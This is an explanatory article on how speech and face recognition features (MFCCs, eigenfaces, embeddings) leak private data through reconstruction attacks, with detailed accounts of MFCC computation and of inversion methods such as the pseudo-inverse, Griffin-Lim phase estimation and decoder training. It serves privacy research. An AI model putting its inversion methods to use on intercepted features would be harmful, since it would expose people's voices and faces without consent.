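# Reconstructing speech from MFCCs and faces from eigenfaces: how classification features leak private data

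## Features, classifiers and what a reconstruction attack is

Many programs that recognise speech or faces compute a short list of numbers, called features, from the recording or photograph and classify those instead of the original. A reconstruction attack is an attempt to recover the original from the features, or at least a likeness close enough that a listener can make out the words or a viewer can recognise the face.

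Mobile phones were an early case. In 2000 the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published a standard under which a phone computes features from the speaker's voice and sends them to a remote server, which works out the words. Engineers call this offloading. A later edition, *Distributed speech recognition; Front-end feature extraction algorithm; Compression algorithms* (2003), specifies that a phone sampling sound 8,000 times a second cuts the signal into overlapping frames of 200 samples (25 milliseconds), starting a new frame every 80 samples. From each frame the phone computes 14 numbers. Thirteen are mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the frame's smoothed spectrum, and the last is the frame's energy. At 100 frames a second, the phone reduces 8,000 samples to 1,400 numbers.

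The reasons for sending features instead of speech were practical. In *Enabling New Speech Driven Services for Mobile Devices*, Pearce (2000) wrote that phones of the time lacked the memory and computing power to recognise a large vocabulary, and that the ordinary voice channel damaged the sound before a server could use it. Features needed only 4,800 bits a second and were damaged less in transmission. On a very poor connection, a recogniser working from features got about 92% of spoken digits right, compared with 78% for speech sent over the voice channel. Pearce, who chaired the ETSI working group, also listed easier mixing of voice with data and steady accuracy across networks as benefits, but he did not list privacy.

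Wu, Liang and colleagues (2021) observed in *Understanding the Tradeoffs in Client-side Privacy for Downstream Speech Tasks* that cloud speech services typically take in the audio itself. Face recognition systems mostly store features, called templates, instead of photographs. They do this partly for privacy, according to Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) in *GMoE-FTI*.

### Encoders and classifiers

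The 14 numbers for one frame make up a feature vector, a list of numbers that a program computes from raw data and gives to a classifier in place of that data. The procedure that computes it is called the encoder. Some encoders are fixed recipes, like ETSI's. Others are neural networks trained on many examples, and their feature vectors are called embeddings. Eigenfaces, an older method for faces, fall between the two. A statistical technique called principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of face images varies most, and the feature vector records how far a given face lies along each direction.

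A classifier takes feature vectors and returns a label. For speech, Pathak, Raj and colleagues, in *Privacy Preserving Speech Processing*, write the usual rule as a choice of the class C that maximises

log P(X | C) + log P(C)

where X is the sequence of feature vectors from a recording. P(X | C) is the probability that class C would produce those vectors, according to a model fitted to past examples, and P(C) is how likely the class was beforehand. Short vectors make the fitting much easier. Take a model that tracks how every pair of inputs varies together. For 200 raw samples it has 20,100 separate variances and covariances to estimate. For 14 features it has 105.

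The classes in this rule can be word sequences, which makes the classifier a speech recogniser, or people, in which case it identifies the speaker from the same vectors. A server that receives MFCCs for dictation therefore also has the input it would need to work out who is talking. Pathak and colleagues say a service could also extract gender, ethnicity and emotional state from a voice without the user intending it.

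### Three kinds of leak

Features can leak private data through reconstruction, recognition or attribute inference. Reconstruction recovers the user's raw input or a recognisable likeness of it. Recognition links the features to a particular person. Attribute inference predicts another private fact, such as age or sex. Identity is also an attribute, and much of the literature treats recognition as attribute inference. The related term "model inversion" often means an attack on records that a model memorised during training. The survey *SoK* (2026) distinguishes such attacks from reconstruction of the user's input.

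A good reconstruction usually brings the other two leaks with it, since anyone can then listen or look, but those leaks can also occur without a good reconstruction. Chae and Son (2026), in *From Sound to Occupancy*, measured all three on the same speech. They were designing a microphone sensor to detect whether a room in a building is in use, and wanted to know what someone who captured its output could learn. Two of the feature sets they tested start from the sound level in 64 frequency bands, the same kind of measurement used to compute MFCCs. The detailed set contains all 64 levels, 100 times a second, while the coarse set contains only the average and spread of each band, once a second.

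| Features sent | Words recovered | Speaker identified among 40 | Sex classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, 100 times a second | 94.3% | 98.2% | 94.3% |
| Coarse, once a second | 0.8% | 97.8% | 88.6% |
| Guessing | n/a | 2.5% | 53.0% |

With the coarse features, the decoder recovered almost none of the words, but the speaker was about as easy to identify as before. Chae and Son think this is probably because pitch range and timbre stay fairly stable through an utterance and so survive averaging over a second, while words depend on rapid changes that averaging removes. Their test favoured the attacker in some ways: the speech was clean and close to the microphone, there were only 40 candidates, and the attacker had labelled recordings of each. But the 0.8% shows only that their own decoder failed, and a better one might recover more.

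Faces show the same separation. *Beyond Identity* (2020) tried to predict 113 attributes from the embeddings of two popular face encoders, FaceNet and ArcFace, without reconstructing an image. It could predict 74 of them, 39 easily. Temporary aspects of a person's appearance were especially easy to predict, even though training is supposed to make such encoders ignore them.

Blocking one leak does not necessarily block another. When Chae and Son trained a very small encoder to hide identity, speaker identification fell from 46.6% to 33.6%, but the sex classifier's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 85.5%.

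### What the attacker knows

An attacker starts with a feature vector, which may come from a leaked database, an insider or an intercepted transmission. *LBFTI* (2026) considers these routes for face templates. What the attacker can do with the vector depends on what else they have.

An attacker who has only the vector doesn't know which encoder produced it, but this is less of an obstacle than it seems because commonly used encoders resemble one another. Shen and colleagues trained one reconstruction program on vectors from five face encoders, then tested it on vectors from seven others. On average, a face recogniser accepted the reconstructed faces as the right person 40% more often than it did with earlier methods.

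More often the attacker can obtain the encoder. ETSI published program code along with its standard, so anyone can compute the phone's features from any recording. Users can also run a neural encoder inside an app, even if they cannot read its parameters. A black-box attacker can only run the encoder, or only see its outputs, while a white-box attacker knows its internals. Usage varies, and in *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* (2025) a black-box attacker has only the transmitted vectors.

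An attacker only needs to be able to run the encoder E to produce example pairs. They run it on a photograph x they already own, store x with E(x), and repeat. *Privacy Adversarial Network* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2019) assumes that an encoder distributed to phones is also available to attackers, an assumption that seems hard to avoid. A company that keeps its encoder on a server can count queries and cut off a suspicious customer, but it can't do this for a copy on the attacker's own phone. The number of pairs is then limited only by the number of photographs, and in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) the attacker can collect public ones from the internet or generate synthetic ones. Their quality still matters. In *PrivDFS* (2025), strong and weak attackers differ mainly in how much data they have and how closely it resembles the victim's.

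None of the pairs needs to involve the victim. Chae and Son trained their speech decoder on 40 speakers and tested it on 40 others, and it recovered 94.3% of the words from the detailed features. Recognition is more demanding in this one respect, because the attacker needs a labelled sample of the person to compare against.

*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (2025) compares the two main ways to run the attack. An attacker with pairs of inputs and their features can train a decoder D so that D(E(x)) comes as close as possible to x. The decoder then reconstructs an input from each stolen vector in a single pass. An attacker with the full encoder can skip the training. They start from a guess x′ and repeatedly adjust it to shrink the gap ‖E(x′) − z‖² between its features and the stolen vector z. White-box access lets the attacker calculate which way to adjust each pixel.

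### Why a shorter list is not encryption

Conversion to features "by itself provides no privacy", according to Pathak and colleagues, although replacing 200 samples with fourteen numbers can look like scrambling.

Encryption lets anyone with the key recover the message exactly, and should reveal nothing useful to anyone else. A good scheme also adds fresh randomness, so that the same message looks different each time it is encrypted. Feature extraction has no key and usually no randomness. Without randomness, the same recording always gives the same vector, so an attacker can test a guess by running it through the encoder and comparing the vectors. The server also has to classify the vector as it is, so any information the task needs must be readable from it.

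The shorter list does create ambiguity. Many different waveforms share the same 14 numbers, and no procedure can tell for certain which of them the phone picked up. But few of them could have come from a human throat. A waveform of 200 random samples sounds like hiss, and an image of random pixels looks like static. Speech and faces make up a tiny fraction of all possible signals, so an attacker who knows their typical structure can rule out most of the candidates before starting.

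Engineers at IBM and Motorola used this for a legitimate purpose when they extended the ETSI standard so that servers could play speech back, for instance to let a person check a banking instruction later. The phone sends 13 coefficients per frame out of a possible 23. For voiced sounds, Ramabadran, Sorin and colleagues (2003), in *The ETSI Extended Distributed Speech Recognition (DSR) Standards*, filled in the missing ten with averages from a large speech database. The server looks up these averages by pitch, which the phone had to send as extra data. The server generated the phase (the timing of each frequency component) from stored patterns and random numbers. The reconstructed speech was highly intelligible and roughly matched the original's spectral envelope (the smooth outline of its spectrum), but not its waveform. *Speech feature extraction and reconstruction* covers a method that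 predicts pitch from the MFCCs themselves, so the phone doesn't need to send it.

Modern generators fill in far more of the missing information. In *How Much Audio Is Left In An Embedding?*, Glytsos and McFee (2026) adapted a music generator to rebuild five-second instrumental clips from embeddings. The generator used the embedding where it could and filled in the rest with guesses based on its prior training. With one vector of 512 numbers per clip, an automatic tagger gave the original and the rebuilt version about 75% of the same descriptive tags. The texture and mix of instruments were often similar, but exact pitch and timing could be wrong. When Glytsos and McFee used each rebuilt clip to search for its source among 26,367 candidates, the right one came first 0.6% of the time. That is well above chance, but most of the rebuilt clips were plausible music that poorly matched the original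 recording.

### How researchers score an attack

The usual score for words is the word error rate, which NIST's *ASR Metrics* defines as the number of inserted, missing and substituted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% because a recogniser given noise may produce long invented transcripts. Chae and Son therefore measured the share of true words recovered in the right order.

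PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) automatically estimates how listeners would rate a piece of speech by comparing it with a clean reference. Raw scores run from −0.5 to 4.5, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, 2003). Researchers often give the range as 1 to 4.5, which comes from a later conversion to the scale of listeners' opinions. In *Navigating PESQ*, Torcoli, Halimeh and Habets (2025) found that two versions of the measure could differ by as much as 1.86 points on the same audio, so scores from different papers may not be comparable. ITU's standard for the measure, *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001), ceased to be current in January 2024, but PESQ is still widely used.

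Mean squared error is the average, over all samples or pixels, of the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Liu and colleagues treat a larger error as a sign of better privacy. But two sound waves with different phases can sound much alike even though their values differ at nearly every sample, so a large error does not show that the words are unintelligible.

For faces, the match rate is the share of rebuilt faces that a recogniser accepts as the true person. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) at the identity-checking company Persona compare embeddings of the rebuilt face and the real photograph, and count a match when their similarity reaches a threshold. The embeddings come from a recogniser separate from the encoder under attack, which guards against pictures that merely suit that encoder's quirks. The choice of threshold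 can change the result greatly. George and colleagues set theirs where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, while operators of real systems aim for between one false acceptance in 10,000 comparisons and one in a million, so a face that counts as a match in the laboratory might not get past a working system. They also caution that a failed reconstruction does not prove privacy, since the outcome depends on the attacker's generator and computing power.

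## How MFCCs are computed and what each step discards

### Source and filter

Speech engineers usually model a voice as a source of sound followed by a filter. In vowels, the source is the vibration of the vocal folds. In sounds such as "s" and "f", it is the hiss of air forced through a narrow gap, and in "z" and "v" both sources act together. The filter is the vocal tract, which strengthens some frequencies and weakens others. Pitch, the rate at which the folds vibrate, is typically 125 times a second (125 Hz) for men, 220 Hz for women and 300 Hz for children, according to the Oxford University Phonetics Laboratory's *The Source-Filter Model of Speech Production*.

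The vibrating vocal folds produce energy at the pitch and at its multiples, called harmonics. A 125 Hz voice has 32 of them up to 4,000 Hz. The vocal tract resonates at certain frequencies and makes the harmonics near them louder, creating peaks called formants. Their positions depend on how wide the tract is at each point along its length. Moving the tongue shifts the formants, while tightening the vocal folds spreads the harmonics further apart, so a singer can hold one vowel across several notes. The spectral envelope is the curve that runs over the tops of the harmonics.

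If E is the spectrum of the source and H is the response of the filter, the spectrum X of the speech has magnitude |X| = |E| × |H| at each frequency. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log|X| = log|E| + log|H|

The filter term changes slowly with frequency because the vocal tract has only a few broad resonances. For a voiced sound, the source term rises and falls once per harmonic. A second transform, applied to the log spectrum, separates slow variation from fast, and so roughly separates the filter from the source. Its output is called the cepstrum. Aalto University's *Cepstrum and MFCC* shows the cepstrum of a voice at 143 Hz. The formants occupy the low end, and the pitch appears as a separate peak at 7 milliseconds, the time between vibrations. MFCCs are a cepstrum computed on a frequency scale modelled on human hearing.

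### The formula

Boucheron, De Leon and Sandoval (2011), in *Low Bit-Rate Speech Coding through Quantization of Mel-Frequency Cepstral Coefficients*, write the computation for one frame as

M = DCT(log(Φ|X|²))

- X is the Fourier transform of the frame, a list of complex numbers that each give the strength and phase of one frequency.
- |X|² is the power at each frequency, with the phase removed.
- Φ is a matrix of weights, the mel filter bank. Each filter adds up the power in a band of neighbouring frequencies, counting the middle of the band most and its edges least.
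- The logarithm acts on each band's total separately.
- DCT is the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the list of band values as a sum of cosine curves.
- M is the resulting list of MFCCs.

The mel filters sum power before the logarithm, so the voice source and the vocal-tract filter do not separate exactly. According to the textbook chapter *Speech Signal Representations*, they still separate approximately, and the features are more robust to noise than they would be if the logarithm came first.

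### One frame of the ETSI encoder

In the basic ETSI encoder, the phone removes any constant offset from the signal, then cuts it into overlapping 200-sample frames, with each sample falling into two or three of them. Within each frame, it subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample to boost the high frequencies, where voiced speech is weak. The phone then multiplies the frame by a Hamming window, a curve that fades both ends to 8% of full strength. Without the fade, the abrupt edges would smear energy from strong harmonics over weak ones.

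The phone adds 56 zeros to make 256 samples and takes the Fourier transform. Half of the output mirrors the other half, which leaves 129 distinct frequencies from 0 to 4,000 Hz, spaced 31.25 Hz apart. The added zeros make this spacing finer but don't sharpen the spectrum, because sharpness depends on the length of the window. According to *Speech Signal Representations*, a Hamming window must contain at least two pitch periods for the harmonics to be distinct. A 25-millisecond window meets this condition for any voice above 80 Hz, about the bottom of an ordinary man's range, so the pitch is still clearly visible at this stage.

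Next the phone discards the phase and keeps the 129 magnitudes. ETSI applies its filters to |X| itself and not to the power |X|² of the general formula, which makes no difference to what gets lost. The filters follow the mel scale, an approximation to how far apart two pitches sound to a listener:

mel(f) = 2595 log₁₀(1 + f/700)

ETSI places 23 overlapping filters at equal steps on this scale, between 64 Hz and 4,000 Hz. In hertz the steps are far from equal. The lowest filter covers five of the 129 magnitudes, from about 63 to 188 Hz, while the highest covers 22, from about 3,340 to 4,000 Hz. The phone takes the natural logarithm of each filter's output, calls the results f₁ to f₂₃, and computes

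Cᵢ = Σⱼ fⱼ cos(πi(j − 0.5)/23), for i = 0 to 12

with j running over the 23 bands. For C₀ the cosine is 1 everywhere, so C₀ is the plain sum of the log outputs and measures overall level. For C₁ the cosine falls from about +1 at the lowest band to about −1 at the highest, so C₁ is large when low frequencies dominate. Each further coefficient measures a ripple with half a cycle more across the 23 bands. The ripple for C₁₂ repeats about every four bands, and the one for C₂₂, the last in a full transform, comes close to alternating between neighbours. The phone stops at C₁₂.

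At 100 frames a second, 13 coefficients per frame make 1,300 coefficients a second, compared with 8,000 samples a second in the original sound. The phone also sends a separate energy value, which largely duplicates C₀. Before transmission, the phone groups the 14 values into pairs and replaces each pair with the nearest entry in a fixed table, which reduces each frame to 44 bits.

### Which steps lose information

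| Step | What remains of each frame | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|
| Cut into overlapping frames | 200 samples | Yes |
| Boost high frequencies, apply window | 200 samples | Yes, with the opposite filter and by dividing by the window |
| Fourier transform | 129 complex numbers | Yes |
| Keep magnitudes only | 129 numbers | No, phase is lost |
| Mel filter bank | 23 numbers | No, detail within each band is lost |
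| Logarithm | 23 numbers | Yes, by taking exponentials |
| Full cosine transform | 23 numbers | Yes, with the inverse transform |
| Keep the first 13 coefficients | 13 numbers | No, the ten finest ripples are lost |
| Round to table entries | 44 bits | No, small errors remain |

Discarding phase removes half of every complex number, but the frames overlap so heavily that 12,900 magnitudes remain for each second of speech, more than the 8,000 original samples. The overlap also restricts which combinations of phases are possible. The filter bank then reduces the count to 2,300, and the final selection of coefficients reduces it to 1,300. By this count, most of the loss comes from the filter bank.

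An attacker can't reverse the filters exactly even with all 23 outputs. Ramabadran and colleagues point out that a voice generally has more than 23 harmonics, so many different sets of harmonic strengths could produce the same outputs. A 125 Hz voice has 32 unknown strengths to fit to 23 measurements. A 220 Hz voice has only 18 harmonics below 4,000 Hz, but the attacker doesn't know their exact frequencies unless the pitch is also available.

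An attacker who has only 13 of the 23 coefficients can set the missing ten to zero, run the inverse cosine transform and take exponentials, but the result is a smoothed version of the 23 original filterbank values.

### Why 13 coefficients blur the pitch and 70 keep it

ETSI's highest filter adds together about six harmonics of a 125 Hz voice, so its output reflects their combined strength but not their spacing. The lowest few filters are narrow enough to respond mainly to one harmonic each, which leaves some trace of the pitch as a ripple from band to band. Most of this ripple is too fast for the first 13 coefficients to capture, so the phone discards it. The slower cosines capture the broader formants well, so the coefficients keep the spectral envelope but lose most of the harmonic peaks.

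This account is less accurate for high voices. The harmonics of a child's voice at 300 Hz are three or four of the lower bands apart. This spacing produces a ripple close to the slowest one that the phone discards, so more of the pitch information may remain. The wide spacing also makes the envelope harder to measure, because only the harmonics show its height.

Although MFCCs blur pitch, it can still be predicted from 13 of them because pitch and the spectral envelope are correlated, as Boucheron and colleagues explain. The predictions can get worse when one model has to serve all speakers. The predicted pitch is plausible for that kind of voice at that moment, but it may differ from the one the speaker used.

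Boucheron and colleagues wanted to rebuild speech without predicting or sending the pitch, so they changed the filter bank to use 70 filters and kept all 70 coefficients. Their frames last 30 milliseconds, which puts the frequencies of the Fourier transform 33⅓ Hz apart, and they assigned 30 filters to the 30 frequencies in the first 1,000 Hz. With one filter per frequency, the filter bank merges nothing in that range, and the harmonics pass through intact.

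The cosine transform then places different properties of the voice in different ranges of coefficients. Counting from one, Boucheron and colleagues link coefficient 1 to energy, roughly 2–14 to formants, and roughly 15–30 to pitch. ETSI's 13 coefficients would be 1–13 in this count, so the cut falls about where formants give way to pitch, though the match is loose because the two filter banks differ. The boundaries also describe a tendency across many voices, and in any particular frame some pitch information may lie below coefficient 15.

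Keeping more coefficients would help little without the narrower filters. If ETSI's phone sent all 23 coefficients, the receiver would recover the filter outputs exactly, but the upper filters would already have merged the harmonics. The high-resolution version also sends far more data, about 4,700 coefficients a second, but still lacks the phase and the fine detail above 1,000 Hz.

Speech recognisers normally use 13 to 20 coefficients per frame, and Boucheron and colleagues include a procedure for converting their 70 coefficients to a shorter set for a recogniser. Many recognition services therefore don't need the pitch detail in the longer set.

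### Why the envelope is enough for a listener

According to *Speech Signal Representations*, both people and machines tell speech sounds apart mostly by the filter. The first three formants matter most for this, and all three lie below 4,000 Hz, within the range of ETSI's phone. Engineers therefore designed recognition features to keep the envelope and ignore the source. Those features also preserve what a human listener needs to make out the words. This is bad for privacy, and it is hard to see how a general-purpose speech recogniser could avoid it.

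Hearing researchers have used noise vocoding to test how much detail listeners need to understand speech. As *Neural Oscillations Carry Speech Rhythm through to Comprehension* describes, a program splits speech into frequency bands, measures how the loudness of each band rises and falls, applies those changes to noise in the same band, and adds the bands together. The result has no harmonics and sounds like a harsh whisper. More bands make it easier to understand. In *The Intelligibility of Interrupted Speech*, young listeners with normal hearing identified sentences with eight bands as well as they identified unprocessed ones.

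Thirteen coefficients can describe the shape of the spectrum in more detail than eight bands can, although a vocoder may follow loudness more closely in time than 100 frames a second allow. This difference probably matters more for the sound of the voice than for the words. Listeners can often tell a talker's sex from vocoded speech. *Speech intelligibility and talker gender classification with noise-vocoded and tone-vocoded speech* attributes this to rapid loudness fluctuations at the rate of the pitch and to formant positions, which reflect the length of the vocal tract. ETSI's frames are too far apart to capture the fluctuations, but the formant positions survive, so speech rebuilt with an invented pitch could still sound male or female because of the speaker's own formants. The higher formants also depend more on the speaker than on the sound being spoken, so the envelope carries some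 of the speaker's identity along with the words.

In some languages, such as Mandarin, Cantonese and Thai, the envelope is not enough to identify every word, because pitch distinguishes words that otherwise sound alike. ETSI's *Distributed speech recognition; Extended front-end feature extraction algorithm; Compression algorithms* (2003) notes that sending pitch separately can improve recognition of these three languages. A listener given only the envelope of a Mandarin sentence would have to rely more on context.

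### Where MFCCs are still in use

Log-mel spectrograms have replaced MFCCs in much of audio classification. A log-mel spectrogram is a grid of band levels over time, produced by stopping the computation above after the logarithm, before the cosine transform and the dropping of coefficients. The cosine transform makes the numbers nearly uncorrelated, which suits simple statistical models, but neural networks can learn from the whole grid. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a general move towards log-mel spectrograms. Early systems for verifying a speaker's identity used 13 MFCCs per frame, while recent ones use 80 or more log-mel bands. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026) uses 40 or 80 bands, with the same 25-millisecond window and 10-millisecond step as ETSI.

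Emotion recognition researchers have moved further from MFCCs, first to spectrograms and then to embeddings from neural encoders such as wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, which learn from large amounts of unlabelled speech. McLoughlin and colleagues explain that the smoothing in MFCCs can remove high-frequency cues to emotional arousal.

MFCCs are still used on devices with little computing power and in combination with newer features. *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (2025) reports that they are still widely used for keyword spotting, in which a small device listens for a few set words, although many designers prefer log-mel input. *Two Views, One Truth* (2025) lists them among the three most common hand-designed features for detecting faked speech and combines such features with wav2vec 2.0 embeddings. *[b] = [d]* (2026), a study of how neural encoders represent speech sounds, uses them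 as a baseline.

On small tasks, either MFCCs or spectrograms can perform better. *A Multimodal Neural Network for Recognizing Subjective Self-Disclosure Towards Social Robots* (2025) used MFCCs because they did better than log-mel spectrograms in initial tests, although its predecessor had favoured spectrograms. *Dynamic Fusion Multimodal Network for SpeechWellness Detection* (2025) used spectrograms because they reached 49% accuracy against 48% for MFCCs. That gap is weak grounds for preferring either, and MFCCs did better on one of the paper's three tasks.

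Moving away from MFCCs mostly makes privacy worse. Anyone with a log-mel spectrogram can compute MFCCs from it, but 13 MFCCs are not enough to recover the full spectrogram. Modern spectrograms also often have several times as many bands as ETSI's 23. Learned embeddings are harder to judge because no engineer chose what they discard. McLoughlin and colleagues cite some evidence that the middle layers of WavLM encode the movement of pitch over time, which a short list of MFCCs mostly blurs.

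## Rebuilding speech from MFCCs with signal processing

A program that turns MFCCs back into sound can undo the cosine transform and the logarithm, but it has to supply the phase, the detail inside each mel band and any coefficients the sender dropped. Before neural networks became the usual method, engineers did this in three main ways. Direct inversion reverses the computation step by step and fills each gap with a neutral guess. Sinusoidal synthesis builds the speech from sine waves, using a pitch value that the phone sends with the MFCCs. Pitch prediction uses the same synthesis but estimates the pitch from the MFCCs, so the phone sends nothing extra.

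### Why engineers wanted the speech back

The early work was meant for practical uses, not attacks. Tychtl and Psutka (1999) wrote in *Speech production based on the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients* that practical dialogue systems sometimes need to reconstruct speech from saved or transmitted MFCCs. An IBM patent by Chazan, Cohen and Hoory, *Method and system for speech reconstruction from speech recognition features*, describes a listener at another station who wants to hear the speaker when the connection has too little bandwidth to carry the original speech.

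ETSI's extended standard, *Speech Processing, Transmission and Quality Aspects (STQ); Distributed speech recognition* (2003), lists three uses for reconstructed speech. People could check stored banking instructions, sometimes to satisfy legal procedure. A company could have people listen to utterances collected from a working service, then use those utterances to retrain its recogniser. Finally, people and machines could share the work of dictation. Milner, Shao and Darch, in *Fundamental Frequency and Voicing Prediction from MFCCs for Speech Reconstruction*, also wanted people to be able to listen to the recogniser's input in cases of dispute.

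The standard's designers therefore asked for reconstruction and included extra data to support it. Reconstruction still affected privacy, because a customer who knew that the phone sent only features might not have expected employees to listen to the reconstructed speech.

*Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (2023) later used the same tools in an attack. The attacker intercepts gradients, the corrections that a device sends while it helps to train a shared model. The attacker works out the speech features from the gradients, then turns those features into sound with existing methods for direct inversion.

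### Direct inversion

Boucheron and colleagues developed direct inversion for a speech codec, a system that compresses speech for transmission. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Apply the inverse cosine transform to the MFCCs and take exponentials. This gives z, the list of band totals.
2. Multiply z by a pseudo-inverse of the filter matrix Φ to estimate the power at each frequency.
3. Take square roots to turn power into magnitude.
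4. Estimate the phase by repeated Fourier transforms, and join the frames into a continuous sound.

If the sender dropped some coefficients, the program sets them to zero before the first step.

The second step is hard because Φ has fewer filters than there are frequencies, so infinitely many power spectra y satisfy Φy = z. The pseudo-inverse picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. Min, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Speech Reconstruction Algorithm via Iteratively Reweighted ℓ2 Minimization for MFCC Codec*, write it as

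ŷ = Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹z

Multiplying this estimate by Φ gives z again, so it reproduces every band total exactly. Boucheron and colleagues print the pseudo-inverse as (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ, which applies when there are more filters than frequencies. They use 70 filters and 121 distinct frequencies, so ΦᵀΦ would be a 121 × 121 matrix with at most 70 independent rows, which has no inverse. They correctly describe the solution as the one with the smallest norm, so the mistake is probably in the printed formula and not in their program.

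The pseudo-inverse preserves the spectral envelope of a voice but smears the harmonics, because it spreads the power over a band in the shape of the filter. Suppose a single filter gives three neighbouring frequencies the weights ½, 1 and ½, and the weighted sum is 6. The true powers might be 0, 6, 0, with a harmonic in the middle, or 12, 0, 0, with a harmonic at the edge. The pseudo-inverse returns 2, 4, 2 in both cases.

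Where filters overlap, the pseudo-inverse can also return negative power, which is physically impossible. *Speech waveform synthesis from MFCC sequences with generative adversarial networks* (2018) sets these negative values to zero. Another option is to search only non-negative spectra for the one whose band totals come closest to z. According to *Signal Reconstruction from Mel-spectrogram Based on Bi-level Consistency* (2023), popular audio packages, including the free Python library Librosa, invert mel spectrograms this way before estimating phase. An attacker with the right settings could therefore do most of the reconstruction with existing software.

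#### Estimating the phase

To estimate the phase, Boucheron and colleagues used Griffin and Lim's 1984 method. The program starts with white noise, cuts it into overlapping frames and takes the Fourier transform of each. It keeps the phases, replaces the magnitudes with the estimated ones, transforms back and adds the overlapping frames together. Then it repeats the process on the result.

The method works only if the frames overlap. A single frame can have any phases, so without overlap the second pass would change nothing. With overlap, neighbouring frames must match on the samples they share, and each pass reduces the mismatch. The resulting phases are compatible with one another, but they are not the speaker's. The earlier inversion of the filters makes compatible phases harder to find, because it treats every frame separately and may produce a sequence of magnitudes that no real sound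 could have.

#### How good the result is

Boucheron and colleagues tested the method on speech from eight men and eight women in TIMIT, a collection of read American English sentences. On PESQ, the automatic quality measure, the original recordings scored 4.5. Speech rebuilt from 40 coefficients scored about 3.25 when the program made at least 50 passes over the phase. With 70 coefficients, it scored 3.58 after 100 passes and only about 3.6 after 500. Quality fell rapidly below 40 coefficients, so the number of coefficients mattered much more than the number of passes.

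A speech recogniser's usual 13 to 20 coefficients are well into the range where quality falls. Min and colleagues measured this range with 15 men and 15 women from TIMIT. They also tried to improve on the pseudo-inverse by using the fact that the power of a voiced sound is concentrated in peaks. Their program repeatedly solves

minimise ‖W⁻¹y‖² subject to Φy = z

where W is a diagonal matrix that the program rebuilds in each round from the square roots of the previous estimate. A frequency that received a lot of power in one round becomes cheaper to use in the next, so power gathers into peaks. In the three-frequency example, 2, 4, 2 becomes 1.2, 4.8, 1.2 after one round and then approaches 0, 6, 0. That is right if the harmonic was in the middle and wrong if it was at the edge. In a real filter bank, the overlapping neighbours help to settle which.

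The table gives their results for both methods. STOI (short-time objective intelligibility) is an automatic estimate of how easy speech is to understand. A higher score is better, but the score is not the percentage of words a listener would get right.

| Filters | PESQ, pseudo-inverse | PESQ, peaked spectrum | STOI, pseudo-inverse | STOI, peaked spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.81 | 2.06 | 74.4 | 78.2 |
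| 20 | 2.23 | 2.54 | 81.1 | 85.9 |
| 30 | 2.57 | 3.17 | 84.7 | 90.9 |
| 40 | 2.85 | 3.61 | 87.4 | 93.1 |
| 50 | 3.07 | 4.01 | 89.1 | 94.0 |
| 70 | 3.95 | 4.21 | 94.4 | 94.8 |

Favouring peaks helped most with 40 to 60 filters. With 20 it added only 0.3 PESQ points, presumably because too many harmonics share each band for the program to separate them. Across their tests, it added an average of about 0.79 points for women's voices and 0.31 for men's. (Their text gives 0.94 for women, but the scores they list average to 0.79.) Women's harmonics tend to be further apart, so there are fewer peaks to find. Even the pseudo-inverse scores differ from those of Boucheron and colleagues, at 2.85 rather than about 3.25 with 40 filters.

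ETSI's phone uses 23 filters, so the row for 20 is the closest match. It somewhat overstates the quality to expect from the phone's features, because Min and colleagues kept every coefficient while the phone drops ten. The speech in that row sounds poor but may well be understandable. Neither team asked listeners to write down the words at this resolution, but listeners need few bands to follow noise-vocoded speech, so it would be surprising if most of the words were lost.

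Rounding the coefficients does little to prevent reconstruction. Boucheron and colleagues compressed their 70 coefficients to 2,400 bits a second, and a speech recogniser still got 88.7% of words right, compared with 88.2% for uncompressed speech. At 600 bits a second, or 18 bits per frame, it got 76.6%. Twenty listeners rated the rebuilt speech 3.13 out of 5 at the higher rate and 2.75 at the lower one. The voiced parts sounded muffled, and there were some scratchy noises. An unoptimised program rebuilt 24 seconds of speech in 10 to 15 seconds on an ordinary PC, so an attacker would not have needed much computing power.

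### Sinusoidal synthesis with transmitted pitch

Direct inversion from a short list of MFCCs loses most of the harmonics, but a server that has the pitch can restore them. *Speech reconstruction from mel frequency cepstral coefficients and pitch frequency* (Chazan, Hoory and colleagues, 2000) does this with a sum of sine waves and reports "natural sounding, good quality intelligible speech". *Enhancing distributed speech recognition with back-end speech reconstruction* (Ramabadran, Meunier and colleagues at Motorola, 2001) describes a similar system that added less than 20% to the data a phone sends.

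In *Speech reconstruction from mel-frequency cepstral coefficients using a source-filter model*, Milner and Shao (2002) passed pulses at the transmitted pitch, or white noise for unvoiced sounds, through a filter derived from the MFCCs. Their listeners also found the speech intelligible.

ETSI's extended standards of 2003 combine the IBM and Motorola methods. The phone sends its usual 13 MFCCs and energy value, plus the pitch period and a voicing class, which marks the frame as non-speech, unvoiced, mixed or fully voiced. The additions take 800 bits a second on top of the original 4,800. For each frame, the server then works through these steps:

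1. **Correct the pitch.** Pitch detectors sometimes report a multiple or a fraction of the true value. The server compares each frame with up to ten earlier and eight later ones, corrects the jumps and smooths the result over five frames.
2. **Choose the frequencies.** For a fully voiced frame with a pitch period of P samples, the server places sine waves at multiples of 8000/P Hz. A period of 64 samples gives 32 waves, at multiples of 125 Hz. For an unvoiced frame, it uses 127 waves spaced 31.25 Hz apart. A mixed frame follows the voiced pattern up to 1,200 Hz and the unvoiced pattern above.
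3. **Fill in the dropped coefficients.** For voiced frames, the server takes the missing ten from its table of averages for that pitch.
4. **Compute the magnitudes.** The server estimates how strong each wave should be, as explained below.
5. **Strengthen the formants.** In voiced frames, it boosts harmonics near the formants and weakens others, which makes the speech clearer.
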